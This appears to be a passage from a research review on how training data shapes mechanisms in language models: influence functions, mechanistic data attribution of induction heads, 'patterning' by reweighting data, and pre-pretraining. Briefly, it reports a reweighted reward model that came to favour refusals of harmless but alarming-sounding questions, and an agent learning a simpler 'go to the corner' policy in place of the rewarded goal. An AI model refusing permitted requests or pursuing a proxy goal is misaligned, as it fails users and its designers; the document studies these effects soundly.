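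In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to ask whether models retrieve the answers to mathematical questions or work them out. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning queries covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line between two points for both.

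If a model looks up answers, the most influential documents should contain them. For the 7B model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual queries but only 7.4% of reasoning queries. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, answers to reasoning steps appeared in the 5 million documents but outside this top 500, so a lack of relevant text doesn't explain the low reasoning figures, at least for arithmetic.

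Documents that showed how to solve a problem ranked much higher. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope queries with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. A document that influenced one slope query also tended to influence others with different numbers. Factual queries mostly showed no such correlation, and neither did control queries that looked like the reasoning ones but required no reasoning. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings for reasoning queries about ten times as often as expected by chance.

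Ruis and colleagues note that the models may instead depend on rare documents that contain the answers but were missing from the sample. They consider this unlikely, because the top documents were so relevant and because answers that were in the sample did not rank highly. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but they could not repeat the experiment for pretraining.

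The findings suggest that a model applies a shared procedure to different numbers, but they don't identify the computation behind it. Like Grosse and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues calculated influence only for the feed-forward blocks, which transform information within a position, and treated the attention heads as fixed, so the rankings leave out anything the models learned about reasoning in their attention heads.

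### Checking the rankings by retraining

Two groups have since tested influence rankings by pretraining small models again. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They selected test items that only the first model got right, since the removed sentences must have made the difference, and checked whether the most influential sentences for those items had the property.

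The share of the top ten sentences that had the property varied widely. On the largest model, it reached 86% for quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, so correcting for curvature seems to help.

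But a sentence can be useful without having the property. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such sentences matter. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained 67-million-parameter models without those 60,000 sentences.

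Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency did. This was true for every phenomenon and all five random initialisations. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Low scores in Sindlinger and colleagues' test therefore don't necessarily mean that the rankings are wrong.

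These experiments answer part of the criticism by showing that, in small language models, the rankings pick out groups of sentences that matter much more than random ones. The rankings are less reliable for measuring how much a single document matters. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work where the effect of removing one example varied a lot with the randomness of training. Dai and colleagues warn that the scores may not predict the size of an effect, and may miss groups of redundant sentences that matter only together. Even at this small scale, they retrained 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Both groups measured only the models' preferences between sentences, so their results concern behaviour.

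### Tracing the origins of an attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the method to mechanisms. Their formula differs from the standard one in two ways:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^{\top}\, \hat{H}_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}$$

f_probe replaces the test loss and measures how well a particular part of the model does its job. The gradients and curvature cover only θ_sub, the parameters of that part.

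For a previous-token head, f_probe is the average attention the head gives to the preceding token in random sequences. The parameters are the head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. For an induction head, the researchers repeat a block of random tokens, and f_probe is how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token it should copy. The parameters are all four of the head's matrices, because the head has to attend to the right position and pass on information from it. A higher f_probe means a stronger head, so documents with positive influence strengthen the head.

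Chen and colleagues trained four models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and saved them often enough to capture the period in which the heads formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, that period ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999. They scored every training sample from that period, about a million, and chose the 100,000 that scored highest.

They then retrained the models, either deleting the chosen samples by blocking their gradients or inserting extra copies. Each change affected at most about a tenth of the samples. Deletion delayed or weakened the induction heads and duplication made them form sooner, while the same changes to random samples had little effect. Because the researchers measured the heads' attention directly, this is evidence that data changed a mechanism as well as behaviour. In the smallest model, they also switched off the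 induction head and measured how much this hurt the model's ability to copy. The results followed the same pattern, so the head was doing the copying.

### Repetitive text and in-context learning

Much of the text that ranked highest for induction heads looked like rubbish. It included XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX markup, computer code, rows from databases, and meaningless text such as "AczgAczgAczg". These samples all contained repetition, which an induction head can exploit. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads depend on repeated word pairs, but here the researchers had not set the method to look for repetition.

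Repeated pairs may explain only part of the effect. Chen and colleagues built a stricter control set that matched the chosen samples in repeated two- and three-token phrases, source, and randomness of the text. Duplicating the chosen samples still had a larger effect. The samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the other induction heads in the 14M model, so they seem to matter for the mechanism in general.

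Deleting the chosen samples weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and duplicating them strengthened both. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50 tokens.

The researchers call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is stronger than the correlations in earlier work on large models, but the experiment changed the training data rather than the heads alone, so the repetitive text may also have trained other parts of the model to use context. The researchers acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. Switching off the induction heads in the retrained models and measuring in-context learning again would help separate these explanations.

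Chen and colleagues also tried to generate useful data. They gave the 2,000 top samples from the 14M model to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They added between 10,000 and 100,000 synthetic samples to each model's training and compared induction scores at the end of the training interval.

| | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 160M, using its own patterns |
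|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.432 | 0.472 | 0.304 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| With synthetic data | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.352 | 0.558 | 0.521 |
| Relative gain | 12% | 11% | 16% | 10% | 3% |

Patterns from the smallest model worked at every model size. On the 160M model, they worked better than the model's own patterns. If this held for larger models, the method would need much less compute. However, the table compares synthetic data only with ordinary training, so other repetitive text might have worked just as well. In further tests on the 14M model, synthetic data outperformed natural data with up to 50,000 samples, but natural data did better at 100,000, perhaps because the synthetic patterns lacked variety. The researchers found no clear harm to general language modelling or factual recall.

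Chen and colleagues also ranked documents for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The highest-ranked samples contained looser kinds of repetition, such as lists built on one template and tables of monthly figures. But they didn't retrain these models, so nobody knows whether removing or duplicating the samples would have changed the heads.

Tracking a single head may also be misleading in a larger network. In the 160M model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, as if the function had moved between them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach beyond individual components. It fits a linear model relating sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to the model's tendency to refuse requests, then estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change that relationship. A later section covers research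 that has traced misaligned behaviour to its training data.

### Speeding up a mechanism or determining whether it forms

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the researchers deleted the influential samples, duplicated them or left them alone. The choice of samples changed how fast the heads formed but had little effect on their final strength. A follow-up that trained on 100 billion tokens, discussed later, is relevant to whether such a head start lasts.

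Influential samples were also spread evenly through training. When Chen and colleagues replaced those in one 100-step stretch with influential samples from earlier or later in training, the replacements worked too. When they blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the samples, the induction scores still rose noticeably. They conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation, which influential samples speed up.

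All of these experiments left some repetition in the corpus. Deleting the top tenth of samples leaves milder repetition in the rest, and a random 5% of the samples contains roughly the same mix of text as the whole. Aoyama and colleagues changed the mix and found that no induction heads formed when repeated pairs were too rare. So the overall distribution of the data may determine whether a mechanism forms, even if no small set of documents does. Their training runs were short, though, so the rarity of repeated pairs may only have delayed the heads.

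Deleting the documents that most influence a harmful mechanism may not prevent it. If the mechanism is useful across most of the corpus, as induction heads are, deletion may only delay it, which would probably help little when a developer trains on trillions of tokens. A mechanism that is useful for only a few documents may be easier to prevent. For example, Gu and colleagues' models failed to learn rare biographies. But that experiment measured recall rather than a circuit, and Chen and colleagues' retraining covered only induction and previous-token heads, so it is still a guess that rarer mechanisms behave this way. Testing it would require changing the whole training distribution to disfavor a chosen mechanism, and susceptibilities offer a way to calculate such changes.

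## Can training data be calculated to produce a chosen mechanism?

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reverses training data attribution by starting from a desired mechanism and calculating how to reweight the training data so that the mechanism forms. Wang and Murfet both worked at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of how models with many redundant parameters, such as neural networks, learn.

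The method, called patterning, requires a measure of how strongly training favours one solution over another and an estimate of how each training example affects that measure. Researchers can then use the estimate to calculate which changes to the training data would shift the measure in a chosen direction.

### The complexity of a solution

Two models can have the same loss but differ in how tightly the data constrains their parameters. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures this (it has nothing to do with the damping term in the influence formulas). Take a trained solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of it. The coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller:

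$$\lambda = -\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², y can vary freely, and these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then divides the area by only √2, so λ is ½.

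When the data determines every parameter, λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much lower. Wang and Murfet treat λ as a measure of complexity, where a lower value means a simpler solution.

A Bayesian learner prefers simpler solutions. Instead of settling on one parameter setting, it assigns a probability to every setting, and settings that predict the training data better get a higher one. The probability of a solution is the total for all the settings around it, so a solution with more room around it gets a larger total. With n training examples, the odds of solution A against solution B are roughly

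$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\ln n$$

where L is the average loss of each solution on the training data. With 1,000 examples, having a λ that is lower by 1 adds 6.9 to the right-hand side, which means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Having a loss that is lower by 0.01 adds 10. The loss term grows faster as n increases, so complexity decides the outcome only when both solutions fit the data about equally well.

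This applies to two rules that fit the same data. Changing the data can change each rule's λ even if both rules still label every example correctly. A developer who wants to favour one rule can therefore look for data that makes it simpler or makes the other more complex.

### From susceptibilities to data weights

A susceptibility measures how some property of a model responds to a small shift in the training distribution. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for instance, how much a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field. As Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain, physicists can work out this response from the material's random fluctuations without applying a field. The same trick works for a model. The susceptibility of a property φ to a training example z is

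$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\right]$$

where ℓ_z is the loss on z and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over parameter settings near the trained ones. Researchers sample these settings by running gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. Suppose φ tends to be high in the settings that predict z unusually well. Giving z more weight favours those settings, so it raises φ, and the susceptibility is positive.

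Elliott and Murfet show that if the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, the susceptibility is approximately proportional to the influence function. Unlike the influence function, the susceptibility is a covariance, so it is still defined when the Hessian has no inverse. The property φ can be the loss on a test question or something internal, such as the complexity of one attention head. Researchers measure a head's complexity by varying its parameters while freezing the rest of the model.

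The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with a row for each property and a column for each training example. If dh is a small change in the examples' weights, the properties change by dμ = χ dh, ignoring a constant factor. Patterning inverts this relation:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse. It gives the smallest change in the weights that would produce the target change, or come as close to it as possible.

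For example, suppose the susceptibilities of two solutions' complexity to two training examples are as follows.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the wanted solution | 0.3 | 0 |
| Complexity of the unwanted solution | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The target is (−1, +1), so the wanted solution should become simpler and the unwanted one more complex. The first row requires 0.3 × h₁ = −1, so h₁ is about −3.3. The second requires 0.1 × (−3.3) + 0.4 × h₂ = 1, so h₂ is about +3.3. Example 1 should therefore get less weight and example 2 more. The size of the target was arbitrary, so only the direction of the answer matters. Scaling the answer by 0.1 would change the weights from 1 and 1 to about 0.67 and 1.33.

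A shortcut is to weight each example by its *susceptibility gap*, the unwanted solution's susceptibility minus the wanted one's. The gaps here are −0.2 and +0.4, which have the right signs but the wrong proportions. The shortcut is exact when the two rows are uncorrelated and equally large.

### Strengthening and suppressing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and no feed-forward blocks. They measured how the complexity of each of its 16 attention heads responds to individual tokens in the training text. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation, to these measurements. Earlier work on the same model had linked the second component to the induction circuit. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", have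 strongly negative scores on this component.

When the target lies along a single component, the patterning formula reduces to reweighting tokens by their scores on that component. The researchers retrained the model from scratch, multiplying the loss on tokens with strongly negative scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and tokens in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models with different random seeds at each setting.

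With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. The models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The researchers measured where the heads attended, so this is a change in mechanism.

Chen and colleagues' deletions only delayed the heads, perhaps because they left milder repetition in the corpus. A weight of 0, by contrast, removed the reward for continuing repeated phrases across the whole training set. Training ran for about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the heads normally form, but a longer run might still have produced them.

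Changing the weights raised the models' loss on ordinary text, and a weight of 0 raised it most. Suppressing induction also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

The experiment doesn't show that the calculation was necessary. Researchers already knew that induction heads depend on repetition, and the comparison didn't include a simple rule such as reweighting every repeated pair of tokens.

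In two further tests, the researchers edited the text by hand. They had mapped tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities sat close together, and tokens preceded by many spaces formed a distinct "fin". When they shortened every run of spaces and retrained the model, the fin broke up. When they instead added long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar fin appeared for brackets. Adding a pattern to the data can therefore create new structure in a model's responses, although a cluster on the map does not identify a circuit.

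### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The next experiment was an attempt to control which of two rules a model learns. Its task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* A transformer has to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested, as "(())()" is. The training data contains no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. The data is therefore perfectly fit by both the Nested rule, which checks the order, and the Equal-Count rule, which only compares the totals.

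The test uses the missing strings. A model that follows Nested rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 30 trained models to 1,024 training strings. They averaged the results separately for the three models with the highest test accuracy, which had learned Nested, and the three with the lowest, which had learned Equal-Count. Then they looked for the strings where the two averages differed most.

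Two recognisable types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The measurements suggested that adding more of these strings would make Nested more complex. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and closing parentheses tend to outnumber opening ones in the running count. These strings were meant to make Equal-Count more complex. Both rules reject every string of either type, so the labels give no evidence about which rule is right.

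The researchers generated thousands of new strings of each type and replaced some of the original incorrect strings with them. They trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on complexity | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Nested more complex | Nested more complex, Equal-Count almost unchanged | 0.004 |
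| More "almost equal" strings | Equal-Count more complex | Both simpler, Nested by far more | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count, as planned. The "almost equal" strings made Nested more common, as intended, but by simplifying Nested instead of making Equal-Count more complex.

The shift still went in the right direction because a Bayesian learner's preference depends only on the difference between the two coefficients, so lowering Nested's λ by 2 has the same effect on the odds as raising Equal-Count's by 2. The researchers had also chosen the strings by the gap between two susceptibilities, and a string that simplifies Nested can have as large a gap as one that complicates Equal-Count. The gap therefore indicated which rule would benefit, but not whether the string would simplify that rule or complicate the other.

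Wang and Murfet suggest that the individual predictions failed because the theory describes infinitesimal changes and they made large ones. Their procedure may also have contributed. They examined the most extreme strings, described what these had in common, and wrote a program to generate more strings that fitted the description, rather than applying the calculated weights directly. The most extreme strings expected to favour Nested were correctly nested but had no clear pattern, so Wang and Murfet used incorrectly nested ones that were nearly as extreme.

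The method was much better at preventing the Nested rule than at producing it, which is a limitation if Nested is the rule developers want. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how rare each type of string is. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are "almost nested" and 3,700 are "almost equal", so adding more of the rarer type has a larger effect.

Developers could also teach Nested more easily by adding strings like "))((" and labeling them incorrect. Patterning would be more useful when they can't supply such examples. Wang and Murfet discuss an agent rewarded for reaching cheese, which is often in the corner of its environment. The agent may learn to go to the corner instead, because that policy is simpler. They propose using patterning to make such unwanted policies more complex, but have not tested this.

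### Weak points in the argument

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, but developers train models by gradient descent, which follows one path to one set of parameters. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the connection between the two is a hypothesis, and they count their own results as further evidence for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. According to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), theory supports the global version of the learning coefficient only for Bayesian learning, which restricts the coefficient's use with other learning algorithms.

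The parenthesis results suggest the connection may be weak. The original dataset had 200,000 strings. By the formula above, a difference of 1 in λ would give odds of about 200,000 to 1, so a Bayesian learner would almost always pick the same rule unless the two coefficients were very close. But in the experiment, some models learned Nested and others learned Equal-Count from the same strings, depending on the random seed and the order of the data.

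The theory also covers only tiny changes to the data, but the experiments used larger ones. One experiment multiplied the loss on some tokens by 4, and the "almost nested" dataset replaced about 18% of the training strings. In practice, the calculation suggests which direction to change the data in, and researchers find a suitable strength by trial and error.

Inverting the matrix can also magnify errors. If the 0.3 in the worked example were 0.03, the weight on example 1 would be about −33, and an error of 0.01 in that susceptibility could move the weight to −25 or −50. Elliott and Murfet recommend a damped inverse, which limits such errors but introduces some bias.

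A more basic limitation is that researchers must know which mechanism they are aiming for. The parenthesis experiment needed trained models that followed each rule, and the induction experiment needed a circuit that earlier work had identified. A developer who wanted to prevent a harmful mechanism would first need a way to recognise it, ideally in a model that already had it. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly expects that singular learning theory might provide the "knobs" for influencing a model's behaviour but not the right settings for them.

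The method also takes a lot of computing: calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computing needed for training grows with roughly the square of model size, while the computing needed to measure a fixed set of components grows in proportion to model size. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or intervening only during short critical periods. But *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) notes that earlier work had established susceptibilities as a way to study internal structure only in very small language models.

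### A test on a larger model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score possible answers, and developers use the scores to train assistants. Many reward models favour long, heavily formatted answers, partly because the preferred answers in their training data are more often the longer ones.

The team trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. In its easy comparisons, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one. In hard comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in normal ones the styles match. The patterning target was a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on the others. Because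 the team defined the target by benchmark losses, they didn't need an unbiased model to start from.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Calculated weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy didn't improve. Reweighting the pairs by length alone overcorrected the bias and hurt performance on a second benchmark far more, so here the calculation worked better than an obvious simple rule.

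As a serious side effect, the calculated weights lowered accuracy by 44 points on RM-Bench's easy comparisons for harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In these comparisons, the correct choice is a helpful reply rather than a refusal.

Every training pair had its own weight, so the team could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13 points and kept all of the improvement on hard comparisons. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subject area, nearly eliminated the side effect, but it produced a smaller gain on hard comparisons and lowered accuracy on the second benchmark more.

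The same weights worked on other Gemma 2 models, improving hard accuracy by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points at 27 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so reusing the weights within a model family could save a lot of computing.

These changes were again far too large for the theory to guarantee the result, so Wang and colleagues describe the usefulness of the calculated direction at this strength as an experimental finding. About 5% of the calculated weights were negative, and for these the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

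The experiment shows that patterning can change the behaviour of a fairly large model. However, it used preference data for fine-tuning instead of a pretraining corpus, and its targets were losses instead of circuits. The team didn't examine the computations behind the scores, so the retrained model may lack a mechanism that rewards length, or it may still have one and a second mechanism that counteracts it.

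## Do mechanisms encouraged early in training last?

Patterning reweights the data for a whole training run. A less demanding option is to use special data only at the start and hope that what the model learns from it lasts through the ordinary training that follows. Studies of this approach report three outcomes that are easy to confuse: a mechanism forms sooner, the finished model has a lower loss, or the finished model computes its answers differently. Each can happen without the others. For example, when Chen, Luo and Pan duplicated influential samples, induction heads formed sooner but ended up about as strong as usual.

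Faster formation mainly saves computing. For safety, the important outcome is a different final mechanism, because developers deploy the finished model.

### The same text in a different order

*What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained from the same initial parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. A selected set of sequences, totalling 1.2 billion tokens, came first in one model's training and was scattered through the other's.

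The researchers selected text that would help a model look things up in its context. They divide this lookup into binding, matching and transport, which correspond to the three steps of an induction head. They scored the text with Mechanistic Data Attribution, which Chen, Luo and Pan used to trace induction heads to training samples. The first 40% of the selected text scored highly for both binding and matching, and the rest for matching alone. They computed the scores on a separate 350-million-parameter model, at the point in its training when matching was forming. Scores from the end of its training worked less well.

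Matching developed sooner in the reordered model. This model also took only 82 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the ordinary model had after 100 billion. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The reordered model finished at 12.50 and the ordinary model at 12.56. This small gap corresponds to 18 billion tokens because perplexity was falling very slowly by then.

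Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran each order only once at this length. In runs of 3 billion tokens with three different initialisations, reordering lowered perplexity by 1.0% to 1.6%. The advantage seems to shrink with longer training, although it stayed at about 0.4% from 75 billion tokens onwards.

In a side study with 160-million-parameter models, putting the binding-and-matching text before the matching text, rather than mixing the two, improved predictions overall and on mathematics and code. Predictions of web text got very slightly worse, but in the 100-billion-token run the reordered model did better on all six kinds of text, including English and Chinese web pages.

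The study gives no evidence that the final mechanism was different. The early lead in matching had disappeared by 100 billion tokens. None of the attention heads that scored highest at 0.3 billion tokens was still among the top eight at the end.

The web result led the researchers to ask what else limits a model once it can look things up. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Circuit:** the text pairs the invented word "dax" with 7, but the model can't retrieve the 7 when "dax" appears again.
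- **Store:** the model has never learned who wrote a certain set of notes, so it can't answer without a source.
- **Use:** a story gives France a fictional capital, Marseille. Asked about the story, the model answers "Paris" from memory.

They argue that each failure needs different training data. Reordering the data helps the circuit form, and stating a fact in varied ways helps the model store it. To help the model use the fact, they train it on pairs of questions about that fact, with instructions to follow a passage in one and established knowledge in the other.

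They then applied all three treatments in sequence to a 350-million-parameter model. It answered both questions in a pair correctly 5.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% without the early reordering. The paper lists losses to six decimal places, yet all nine differences between the reordered and ordinary models are round numbers, such as 0.020000 and 0.080000. Measured losses would almost never differ by such round amounts, so this experiment deserves little weight until someone explains them or repeats the experiment.

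### Pre-pretraining and the induction circuit

Pre-pretraining means training a model briefly, usually on synthetic sequences, before ordinary pretraining. Some researchers use formal languages such as k-Shuffle Dyck, which has k types of bracket. Every opening bracket must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". Others use procedural data, which comes from simple algorithms, such as one that removes duplicates from a list. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that different procedures improve different skills and that the benefits persist after fine-tuning.

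In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported that pre-pretraining on Shuffle Dyck, a formal language of matched brackets, let a billion-parameter model reach the same loss with a third fewer tokens of natural language. They attributed this to structure that the brackets share with grammar.

*What Survives the Reset* tested what carries over in models with 127 million parameters. The researchers first trained each model on English, German, Turkish, part-of-speech tags or Shuffle Dyck. They then replaced the tokenizer and reset the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the output layer, so only the layers in between could carry anything over. After that, they trained the models on English.

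After 10 million words of this final training, the best models that had started on English had 45% lower perplexity than models with no first phase. Starting on German lowered perplexity by 35%, and starting on Turkish lowered it by 37%, so most of the benefit didn't come from knowledge of English.

The researchers suspected the induction circuit and tested this in three ways, measuring perplexity after 30 million words.

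1. They copied the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from a model pre-pretrained on English into a random one. This gave 79% of the full benefit. Copying the first layer and six random heads gave 37%.
2. They randomised the same parts in the pre-pretrained model and left everything else alone. Only 6% of the benefit remained.
3. They wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random model, using measurements of the original circuit but none of its weights. This gave 102%.

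Together, these tests are strong evidence that the benefit came from the circuit. The hand-built version also rules out the possibility that the copied weights contained hidden knowledge of language.

The circuit also stayed in place during the final training. Without pre-pretraining, induction heads formed in different positions in each of three runs, even when the layers between the embeddings and the output started from identical weights. After pre-pretraining on English, the induction heads common to all three runs were exactly those inherited from that first phase.

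The advantage faded anyway. The table shows how much a first phase of 100 million words lowered perplexity.

| Words of English in the final training | First phase on English | First phase on Shuffle Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 45% | 3% |
| 30 million | 21% | 8% |
| 100 million | 4% | 5% |
| 300 million | 1% | 3% |

The lead from English shrank as the models without pre-pretraining formed their own induction heads from ordinary text. The early mechanism lasted, but it stopped being an advantage. Pre-pretraining determined which heads performed induction, but there is no sign that it changed what they computed.

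This persistence contrasts with the turnover of heads that Chen, Cheng and colleagues saw. Their training run was hundreds of times longer, and they compared the final heads with those from when the circuit was still forming. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

A poor start can also have lasting effects. A first phase of only one million words of natural language raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 and 30 million words of the final training, and by 6% to 13% after 100 million. The researchers don't know why.

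### Results that fail to replicate or fade

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, argue that many of the reported gains from pre-pretraining depend on a weak baseline. They reproduced an earlier experiment with neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a random neural network updates step by step. Training a 400-million-parameter model on these grids first, as pre-pretraining, lowered its perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the standard deviation of the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the baseline model, which had no pre-pretraining, by 9.0%, and the gap between the two models disappeared.

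They also tested whether pre-pretraining is worth the compute. Adding it to a fixed amount of natural language helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, but with the best initialisation the gain was gone by 1 billion. When synthetic data replaced some of the ordinary training, it never lowered the final loss on natural language. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text available, repeating that text worked better than using synthetic data. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens showed no gain either.

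Gains can also depend on the random seed. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on bracket languages before six natural languages, using two tokenizers and three seeds. With their smallest models, this pre-pretraining improved English with all three seeds in seven of eight set-ups, which supports the original finding. For the other five languages, it helped with every seed in only 13 of 40 set-ups and hurt with every seed in six. In the other 21, it helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

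*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the benefit survives at scale. Its models had up to 7 billion parameters, and one size, 3 billion, was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Across four data mixes, Shuffle Dyck raised average benchmark scores by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. At 3 billion parameters, it saved at least 21 billion training tokens. Five hundred extra steps on ordinary text gave almost no gain, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

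The benefit depended on the corpus. On the Olmo 3 mix, scores fell by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and didn't change at 3 billion. Most comparisons also used a single run, which is a weakness given how much seeds affected the results of Riazhskykh and colleagues.

The two large studies don't flatly contradict each other, since Yamaguchi and colleagues report benchmark gains but don't claim a lower loss on held-out text. But Stern and colleagues note that they used only one initialisation scheme, so a better one might close the gap.

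Yamaguchi and colleagues also cast doubt on the grammar explanation. They found that benchmark gains did not consistently accompany better grammar judgements. The gains appeared only with synthetic tasks that made models better at retrieving material from far back in a text, such as repeating an earlier list of nouns. The Shuffle Dyck models in *What Survives the Reset* had no induction heads after their first phase, which counts against the natural explanation that these heads are responsible. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism that models learn from brackets.

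Stern and colleagues suggest that models forget what they learned in the first phase. When training switched to natural language, their models immediately got worse at predicting the synthetic sequences. Making 5% of every batch synthetic throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve predictions of natural language.

However, a model can get worse at predicting brackets while keeping attention heads it first formed while training on brackets. Stern and colleagues reply that their models also forgot code, which shares most of its tokens with ordinary text. But they measured only loss, so their results don't show whether any circuit disappeared.

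### Lasting changes inside a model

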